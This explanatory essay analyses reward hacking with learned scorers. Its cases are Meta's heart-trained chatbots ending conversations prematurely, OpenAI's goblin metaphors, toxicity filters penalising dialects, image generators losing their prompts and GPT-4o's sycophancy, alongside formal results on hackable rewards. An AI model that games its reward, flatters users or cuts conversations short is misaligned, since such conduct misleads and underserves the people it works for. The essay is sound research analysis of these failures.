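Replies containing "bye" became almost four times as common in the aggressive model. In the predictor's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, and users often left a heart to close a conversation. The fine-tuned models said goodbye in conversations that weren't ending. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive model said goodbye each time. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

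Meta's training set had about 100,000 hearts, far more than the hypothetical example above. With that many, the predictor in the example could have learned that the word "bye" had no effect. But goodbyes in answer to gibberish were probably very rare before fine-tuning, so Meta's predictor may still have had few examples to learn from.

The moderate model already had 62% of the aggressive model's increase in "bye", with only about 35% of its increase in hearts, although the paper's summary table lists no visible reward hacking for the moderate model. The greeting example also comes from a comparison between the baseline and the moderate model, and the paper describes the reply as ending the conversation prematurely. The aggressive model added repetition, which is easier to notice.

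The goodbyes account for little of the rise in hearts. Per million prompts, the aggressive model sent about 20,800 more replies with "bye" than the baseline. If each of them was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the roughly 280 additional hearts.

Most of the gain probably came from the model's tone. The replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, according to both a sentiment classifier and the team's own reading. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Reply length changed by at most 2%, so the length bias common in preference rewards can't explain the gain.

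Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, although their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Meta's models learned their tone from hearts, so they may not have lost accuracy in the same way. But the Love predictor would have done little to prevent such a loss, because it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

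### What the 0.95 correlation measured

Before using the predictor as a reward, Meta had good evidence that it worked. For ten earlier models, the team compared the mean Love score on 10,000 prompts with the change in live reactions when Meta had tested each model on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be a strong correlation.

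None of those ten models had been trained directly to earn hearts, so a cheerful reply or a goodbye could still reliably indicate a satisfied user. As in the toy example in the first section, the predictor's accuracy on these models is weak evidence that it would be accurate on a policy trained on its score.

The predictor still ranked the three new models correctly. Their predicted Love scores rose by 18% and 33%, and their live reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predicted gains lie within the intervals for the live gains, so the test can't show that the predictor overestimated them.

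Prediction error alone therefore can't explain the failure. If the policy had only found replies that the predictor overrated, users would have given no more hearts than before. Instead, they gave 28% more to a model that was less helpful by Meta's own measure and tended to end conversations too early. Much of the problem is rating error. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in GPT-4o raises the same question about user feedback. Meta's predictor may still have overrated some replies without this showing in the average, since a user who gets a goodbye in answer to gibberish probably doesn't leave a heart.

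Meta chose hearts partly because they seemed to reflect longer-term satisfaction. New users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot that day, but people who enjoy it probably both leave more hearts and return more often, so increasing hearts might not bring more people back. Even if the whole association were causal, the aggressive model's gain of 0.028 percentage points would raise those odds by only about 0.02%.

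In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a later Meta system for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried a Love predictor again but kept only two predictors of user behaviour, one for a thumbs up and one for whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. They used these to select training examples, while the main reward came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons. A goodbye would presumably lower the predicted chance that a user continues, but ending every reply with a needless question might raise it.

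### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using metaphors about goblins and other creatures to a reward used in training. The reward was meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, but it also favoured these metaphors. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on human ratings or from something else, such as a language model that scores outputs against written instructions. The case is therefore evidence about attribute scorers in general, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fault was rating error and how much was prediction error.

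Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at which responses used the word. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI then audited its rewards by comparing outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

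Comparing outputs for the same task is a better test than Meta's AUROC, because the prompt can't account for the difference, but it doesn't show that the words themselves raised the reward. The reward was supposed to favour playful answers, which are more likely to mention goblins, so the playfulness could explain the higher scores. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring both versions could separate the two explanations. The policy would learn to use the words in either case, since reinforcement learning makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the score.

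Although the reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without it. This is unsurprising, because the same parameters produce both kinds of response and the reward did not discourage goblins elsewhere.

OpenAI describes a second route too, in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The examples then teach the habit directly, without any reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

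This may be why the habit continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other animals unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

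### Toxicity classifiers

Features can accompany low ratings as well as high ones. A toxicity classifier predicts whether people would call a text toxic, and developers use it to steer models away from such text. If many insults mention a minority, the minority's name can raise the toxicity score of a friendly sentence. A model that learns to avoid high scores may then avoid mentioning the minority at all.

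Two studies from 2021 demonstrated this with models that are now very old, though neither study used reinforcement learning. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. One method, which uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the model's internal values as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities.

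Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African American English and white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity started about three times as high on African American English, and the strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 prompts also found that detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

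Xu and colleagues identify two sources of the bias. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, which is a rating error that better annotators would fix. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so these groups' names are common in comments that annotators rightly call toxic. A classifier that raises the score for the name alone is making a prediction error, which would remain even with better annotators.

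In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective API's toxicity scores with human ratings. They sampled 25 continuations of each toxic prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. According to Perspective API, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% to 8% under their strongest combinations of methods. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the outputs with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

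Some of this disagreement would arise even if the model had learned nothing about the classifier's faults. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 90 toxic outputs and 18 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic outputs, it flags 9 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so only 31% are correct. Pushing the score down further then mostly removes harmless text.

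The classifier also exaggerated a difference between dialects. Welbl and colleagues prompted a filtered model with tweets and again took 25 continuations of each. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 samples for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference within the standard errors.

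Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 0.5. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) nevertheless uses the score to measure severity. A reward that treats the score this way could give a model credit for making a harmless sentence look even less suspicious.

Developers still use reinforcement learning to make models less toxic. *Text Detoxification* (2025), for example, uses a reward that combines detoxification quality with preservation of meaning. Perspective API's last day is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers will no longer be able to score new models with the classifier behind many older results. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closure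 as a loss of measurement infrastructure.

### Dialect in newer scorers

Recent audits still find large effects of dialect, which can raise or lower how often a filter flags text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in several dialects. One filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect. If these filters were used as rewards, the first would discourage harmless text in some dialects, and the second would fail to penalize some toxic text.

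*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant audit of reward models, and it tested 17 of them. The models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average when benchmark items were translated by rules into African American English. All 17 also scored the translated replies lower than the originals. On texts that people had written, however, nine models favoured African American English, six favoured the mainstream version and two showed no clear preference. The first test used rule-based translations and the second mostly used tweets scored without a prompt, so neither closely matches real use.

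Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no consistent penalty for African American English in ten newer reward models. She put each reasoning problem in both African American English and standard English, attached the same correct answer, and compared the scores. Eight of the ten models showed a significant difference, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. For example, standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, and African American English scored higher on planning problems. When words were scored in isolation, those found only in the African American English texts scored higher than those found only in the standard English texts.

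The two audits are compatible because they vary different things. Yang changed the dialect of the prompt and kept the answer fixed. A score change that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect which answer training favors. Mire and colleagues also compared two replies to one prompt in African American English, and a score difference there does affect training. All 17 models preferred the reply in mainstream English. Some of that preference may be for natural writing, because the dialect replies came from translation rules, and linguistics students had rated similar output only moderately natural, at 3 out of 5. A policy trained against any of these models would still be rewarded for answering in mainstream English, whichever dialect the user wrote in.

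## What a rated attribute leaves out

A predictor that reproduces the raters' marks exactly can still steer training badly, because people may have rated only some of the qualities that matter. Suppose the value of an image depends on its beauty $a$ and on how well it fits the prompt, $b$, and that a generator has a fixed capacity to divide between the two:

$$U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b = 1.$$

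The square roots mean that each extra bit of a quality is worth less than the bit before. If people rate only beauty, and both they and the predictor measure it perfectly, the reward is simply $a$. Training then moves the generator down this table:

| Beauty $a$ | Fit to prompt $b$ | Value $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

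The value rises and then falls, as in the measured curves of overoptimisation, even though the prediction error is zero throughout. The raters also judged correctly, since they answered the question on the form. The gap between their marks and $U$ still counts as rating error, but no amount of care or extra data about beauty would reduce it.

Of the 0.41 lost between the even split and $a = 1$, 64% is lost as $a$ rises from 0.9 to 1, including 23% between 0.99 and 1.

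### When an omitted attribute makes optimisation costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about this situation. In its model, a state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes that people care about, and its utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the constraint binds, raising one attribute means lowering another. The designers give an AI system a proxy reward that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it includes. The system then changes the state gradually until the proxy reward reaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit.

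Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This isn't necessarily a loss, since in the example above, a generator that started with $a = 0$ would have a value of 1 at both the start and the end.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large. For every level $u$, the possible states with utility at least $u$ must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then ends with a utility of $u$ or less, however low $u$ is.

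The proof uses compactness, which guarantees that among the possible states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the system can get a higher proxy reward by lowering the omitted attribute a little and raising an included one. The states with the highest proxy rewards must therefore all be worth less than $u$. Under some further technical assumptions, diminishing returns, or costs that rise as an attribute grows, are enough to satisfy the compactness condition.

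Their example is a service that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard.

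If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state sets all four to 5, for a total of 20. A service that started with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two at 6.4 would have a total of 18.8. Training on the proxy would first raise that and then bring it down to 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this example meets the conditions of their second theorem. It doesn't quite, because a square stops rising with its attribute below zero, and the loss here is limited.)

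### Where fine-tuning may differ from the model

Fine-tuning rarely optimises the proxy completely. A KL penalty or early stopping can leave the policy near the top of the curve, and the theorems don't describe what happens there.

The lower limit may also be too high for the second theorem to apply. In the square-root example, the fit to the prompt can't fall below zero, so the value can't fall below 1. An image that ignores the prompt is useless, but the harm it does is limited. False medical advice can do much more harm, so the model's assumption looks more reasonable there.

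Ratings also seldom leave out an attribute as completely as the theorem requires. People who rate an answer's helpfulness usually react to its accuracy too, so rewarding helpfulness alone would still protect accuracy to some extent, at least where raters can detect the errors. The LAION aesthetic predictor comes closer to meeting the requirement because it ignores the prompt.

The assumption that attributes compete is harder to assess. A starting policy may be able to improve on every attribute at once, producing more beautiful images that still fit their prompts just as well. The theorems describe what happens once such improvement is no longer possible.

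### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could lead training astray at all. For a single prompt, the average reward of a policy is

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

and $J_U(\pi)$ is the same average for the true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

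$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_U(\pi') < J_U(\pi).$$

A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no change of policy does this, the two rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy never lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms.

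This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time is worth 1.9, but the second proxy gives it only 0.9. The same proxy gives 1 to a policy that cleans only the attic, which is worth 1, so the worse policy scores higher. Generative models are also random policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small change to it), an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because the average proxy reward and the average true reward are both linear in the policy's probabilities, and unless two linear functions rise in the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other. Limiting the set to policies whose proxy reward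 is close to the best, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets.

A predictor can rank every output correctly and still fail the condition. For example, three outputs might be worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while the predictor scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. A policy that always gives the middle output is worth 0.6 and scores 0.5. A policy that gives the best output 30% of the time and the worst 70% of the time is worth 0.55 and scores 0.55, so the worse policy gets the higher score. This reward isn't misspecified by the definition that Wang and colleagues use, because it preserves the ranking of outputs.

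In the standard set-up, where fine-tuning includes a KL penalty, weakening the penalty never makes the optimal policy worse if the proxy and true rewards rank the outputs for a prompt in the same order. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a very good policy with a low proxy reward as a problem, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

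With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding a condition that rules out policies lying along a single line. The correction is necessary because, for example, a reward can only rank two policies correctly, in reverse or equally.

Neural networks fall between these cases. A language model with billions of parameters can represent infinitely many policies, but it has so few parameters compared with the number of possible texts that these policies probably don't contain an open set. If so, the impossibility theorem doesn't strictly apply. That is no reason to assume that a learned reward is safe, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem's result still holds for some infinite sets without an open subset, though not for others. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly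 hackable and that developers should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what a developer would notice. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a starting policy $\pi_0$. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it, the proxy is hackable if the policy $\pi_R^*$ that maximises it is worse than the starting policy:

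$$J_U(\pi_R^*) < J_U(\pi_0).$$

The toy example in the first section counts as hacking. Its reward correlates with acceptability at about 0.82, but the output it scores highest is worth 0.4, compared with an average of 0.74 for the starting policy. In the square-root example, maximising beauty counts as hacking if the generator starts at $a = 0.1$ but not if it starts at $a = 0$, though it ends in the same place either way.

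### Images that lose their prompts

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train an image model to produce pictures with small files after JPEG compression. A computer measures file size exactly, so the reward contained no prediction error for the model to exploit. The model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left. When the team rewarded large files instead, it added fine noise and sharp edges. File size doesn't measure how a picture looks, so the reward did nothing to preserve the pictures' appearance.

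With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the same method turned a model that produced naturalistic images into one that produced artistic drawings. The raters may have liked this style, since the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork. But someone who wants a photograph of a wolf has reason to prefer it to a more beautiful drawing, and the predicted score can't reflect that preference because it doesn't depend on the prompt. Black and colleagues chose not to study overoptimisation, and their main aesthetic results report only the predicted score.

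Prabhudesai and colleagues likewise report how much AlignProp raised the aesthetic score but not how well the resulting images fitted their prompts. For their human study, they used a model trained on Human Preference Score v2, which does take the prompt into account. In 65.6% of 500 judgements, people found this model's images more consistent with the text than the original model's. Including the prompt in the reward probably helped, but they did not compare this model with one trained on the aesthetic score.

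Kang and colleagues measure two problems that the other two papers left out: semantic collapse, in which images stop showing what the prompt describes, and diversity collapse, in which images become alike. They detect semantic collapse with models that score how well an image suits its prompt, including ImageReward. They detect diversity collapse with LPIPS and DreamSim, which measure how different two images look.

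The next table gives their results for a test that limited how many true aesthetic scores each method could obtain. The fine-tuning relied partly on a second predictor trained on those scores. "Bootstrap" and "UCB" are two ways of estimating that predictor's uncertainty, and the methods use this estimate to encourage exploration. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity | DreamSim diversity |
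|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 ± 1.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Uehara and colleagues, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 ± 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Uehara and colleagues, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 ± 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Kang and colleagues, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 ± 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Kang and colleagues, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 ± 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The policy gradient results show why it helps to measure the two kinds of collapse separately. By LPIPS, the method's images were almost as diverse as those from Kang and colleagues' method, but they matched their prompts far less well. The three runs differed so much, though, that the size of this shortfall is very uncertain. The policy gradient method also had the lowest aesthetic score in the table, so poor agreement with the prompt isn't confined to models that score very highly.

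ImageReward is also a learned model, and it could misjudge images unlike any in its training data. In at least one case, though, the images support its assessment. As aesthetic scores rise in a DRaFT run that Kang and colleagues illustrate, the images gradually dissolve into abstract textures and their backgrounds converge on similar patterns.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that beauty and fit to the prompt didn't conflict at these scores. Their method reached the highest aesthetic score in the table and kept strong agreement with the prompt, so a score that high doesn't require giving up the subject of the picture. The aesthetic predictor neither rewards nor penalises losing the wolf, so the outcome depends on what else constrains the model. The small example at the start of this section, in which every gain in beauty reduces fit, therefore overstates the conflict at this stage of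 training.

A reward for matching the prompt also leaves out style, which can change during fine-tuning. In another experiment, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe each picture, and rewarded pictures whose descriptions matched the prompt. Pictures of animals washing dishes or playing chess came to match their prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more like cartoons or artwork. The team suggests that such scenes usually appear as drawings in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily.

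All of these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, released in 2022. A newer generator may start out producing images that match their prompts much better, but an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt would do nothing to preserve that match.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

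The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have contributed to the problem. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

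These are the company's beliefs about a combination of changes, and it published no experiment that tested the thumbs signal alone. It also doesn't say whether it trained a predictor on the reactions, as Meta did with hearts, or computed the signal in some other way. The weight on the signal and the nature of the primary reward are unknown.

Adding a second score to a useful primary reward can weaken the primary reward's effect. In a hypothetical case, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a score based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. With the primary reward alone, the candid reply leads by 0.2. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward and 20% on the thumbs score, the lead falls to 0.06. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the first lead multiplies the odds of candour over flattery by 7.4,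 and the second multiplies them by 1.8.

The model would therefore flatter more often, even though the combined reward is still higher for the candid reply. A second change that shifted the scores by the same amount would put the flattering reply 0.08 ahead. Either change alone could pass a test that checks which reply scores higher, but the two together would fail it.

OpenAI's own tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. The metrics for such user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. When a trial and the reward both count these reactions, the trial is a poor check on the reward, because a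 flattering reply scores well on both.

### Weighted sums of attributes

The obvious remedy for an omitted attribute is to rate it and add it to the reward. For example, *HelpSteer2* used a "goodness score" for reinforcement learning, a weighted sum of helpfulness (0.65), correctness (0.8) and coherence (0.45).

The weights determine how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another. An answer that loses one point for correctness keeps the same reward if it gains 1.23 points for helpfulness. This rarely mattered in the data, where the two ratings nearly always rose and fell together. It matters more if training produces answers that seem helpful but are wrong. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight, so the policy can write longer answers without directly lowering its reward.

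An attribute's influence on the score also depends on how much it varies. In the *HelpSteer2* data, helpfulness varied about twice as much as coherence. Multiplying each standard deviation by its weight gives 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.29 for coherence, so helpfulness affected the score almost three times as much, although its weight is less than one and a half times as large. These standard deviations come from responses written by other models. If the policy learns to get every fact right, correctness no longer distinguishes its answers, and training favours some over others based only on the remaining attributes.

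Even if a reward includes every attribute that matters and weights them correctly at the start, those weights can become wrong as training proceeds. In the square-root example, a generator at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$ gains value at a rate of 1.58 per unit of beauty and 0.53 per unit of fit, so the right weights at that point are three to one. But the reward $3a + b$ is highest at $a = 1$, so a generator trained on it would pass through the best split and end with a value of 1.00, less than the 1.26 it started with.

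No other fixed weights would work here. If one attribute has even slightly more weight, the reward is highest at that attribute's extreme. If the weights are equal, every split earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide training toward any particular one. Where the trade-off between attributes is curved, as in the recommendation example, a weighted sum can be highest at a mixture, but the fixed weights still have to be right for the mixture that training reaches.

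Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the same problem in terms of sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute relative to how much of the constraint it uses up. A proxy built from the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to increase utility only near the current state, and only if the system doesn't waste resources. They therefore propose that people revise the proxy as the state changes. For a language model, that would mean periodically asking people during training to judge the overall value of its current answers, and resetting the reward's weights to match their judgments.

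Prabhudesai and colleagues tried choosing the balance between rewards after training. They trained one image model for aesthetic quality and another for small file size, then took weighted averages of the two sets of added parameters. An equal mixture gave the highest combined reward. A developer could compare images from several mixtures this way without fine-tuning a new model for each balance. Someone would still have to notice any quality that neither reward measures.

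## Comparison with standard RLHF

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from people's judgments of which of two answers is better, whereas an attribute predictor learns from the ratings they give each answer. This changes what a score means and who decides how to trade one quality against another. There is much less evidence that it changes how good the fine-tuned model is.

### Marks and choices

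In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA collected attribute ratings and preferences for the same responses. Raters scored two responses to a prompt on the five *HelpSteer2* attributes, then chose the better one and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as too poor to compare.

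The guidelines for choosing between answers rank following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A rater who picks the accurate answer over the tidier one has therefore already traded formatting for correctness. With attribute ratings, the developer makes that trade-off later by choosing the weight of each attribute.

Forced choices can reveal differences that a five-point scale misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But in roughly 43% of the pairs with an overall preference, the preferred response was only "slightly better", a label the guidelines reserve for pairs that don't differ in correctness or in following instructions. The usual training loss weights these pairs the same as pairs where one answer is right and the other wrong.

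Raters agreed only moderately at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The team filtered the choices much as it had filtered the ratings, and also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average choice rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. The higher kappa doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, because dropping near-ties removes the hardest decisions, and *HelpSteer2* didn't drop responses with middling ratings.

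*HelpSteer* argues that ratings take less work to collect than pairwise comparisons as the number of responses grows. Four responses need four ratings but form six pairs, and ten responses need ten ratings but form 45 pairs. The pair count overstates the difference, because a rater who ranks ten responses settles all 45 pairs without comparing each pair separately.

### What a preference score means

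The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If people chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

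which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

Now add any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to every score:

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Standard RLHF trains a reward model on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, so comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues explain. Suppose a model scores two answers about a carpet stain at 2 and 1, and two answers about a rental contract at −5 and −6. It would fit the data equally well if it scored the contract answers at 7 and 6, so we can't tell from the scores which prompt got the better answers. For the best model that Wang and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that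 scored −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected.

*HelpSteer2* argues that these unknown offsets make fine-tuning harder. They don't change the optimal policy, because the reward affects it only through score differences between answers to the same prompt. A large offset can still make the gradient estimates noisier, but there are simple ways to remove it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and subtracted from each reward the average of the other three, which cancels $f(x)$ exactly.

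Offsets matter when a developer needs an absolute standard, for example to discard all training examples below a certain quality. A rating of 3 is supposed to mean "mostly helpful" for any prompt. A preference model can pick the best of ten answers to a question, but its score doesn't show whether that answer is good enough to use.

In standard RLHF, the gap between two answers' rewards measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, while a difference in ratings measures how much better they think it is. If 95% of raters prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry gap is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, about 2.9, whether that answer corrects a dangerous mistake or just has neater headings. If the raters are unanimous, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling however large the gap grows, whereas a rating model's squared error rises once its prediction exceeds the rating people gave.

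Ratings have these advantages only if raters share a scale. If a strict rater gives the better of two responses a 3 and a lenient rater gives the worse one a 4, the ratings put the responses in the wrong order. When one person rates both responses, constant strictness cancels out, as it does in a comparison. *HelpSteer2* asked each rater to rate both responses for this reason, which makes its ratings partly comparative. *HelpSteer* had people rate each response independently, with one rater per response, so differences in strictness could more easily distort the order.

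### The matched comparison

Wang and colleagues used their two sets of labels to train reward models from the same base, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also tried two variants of the Bradley–Terry loss that use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. With $\Delta$ as the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the losses are

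$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The margin loss asks for a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss instead counts a "much better" pair three times.

| Labels and training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
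| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated parameters | 94.1 |

The best rating model and the best model trained on preferences alone differ by 0.3 points. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a score of 93% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points if every item counted equally. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. Its conclusion that label format doesn't matter much is reasonable for this benchmark. Ignoring preference strength lowered the score more than switching from ratings to preferences did.

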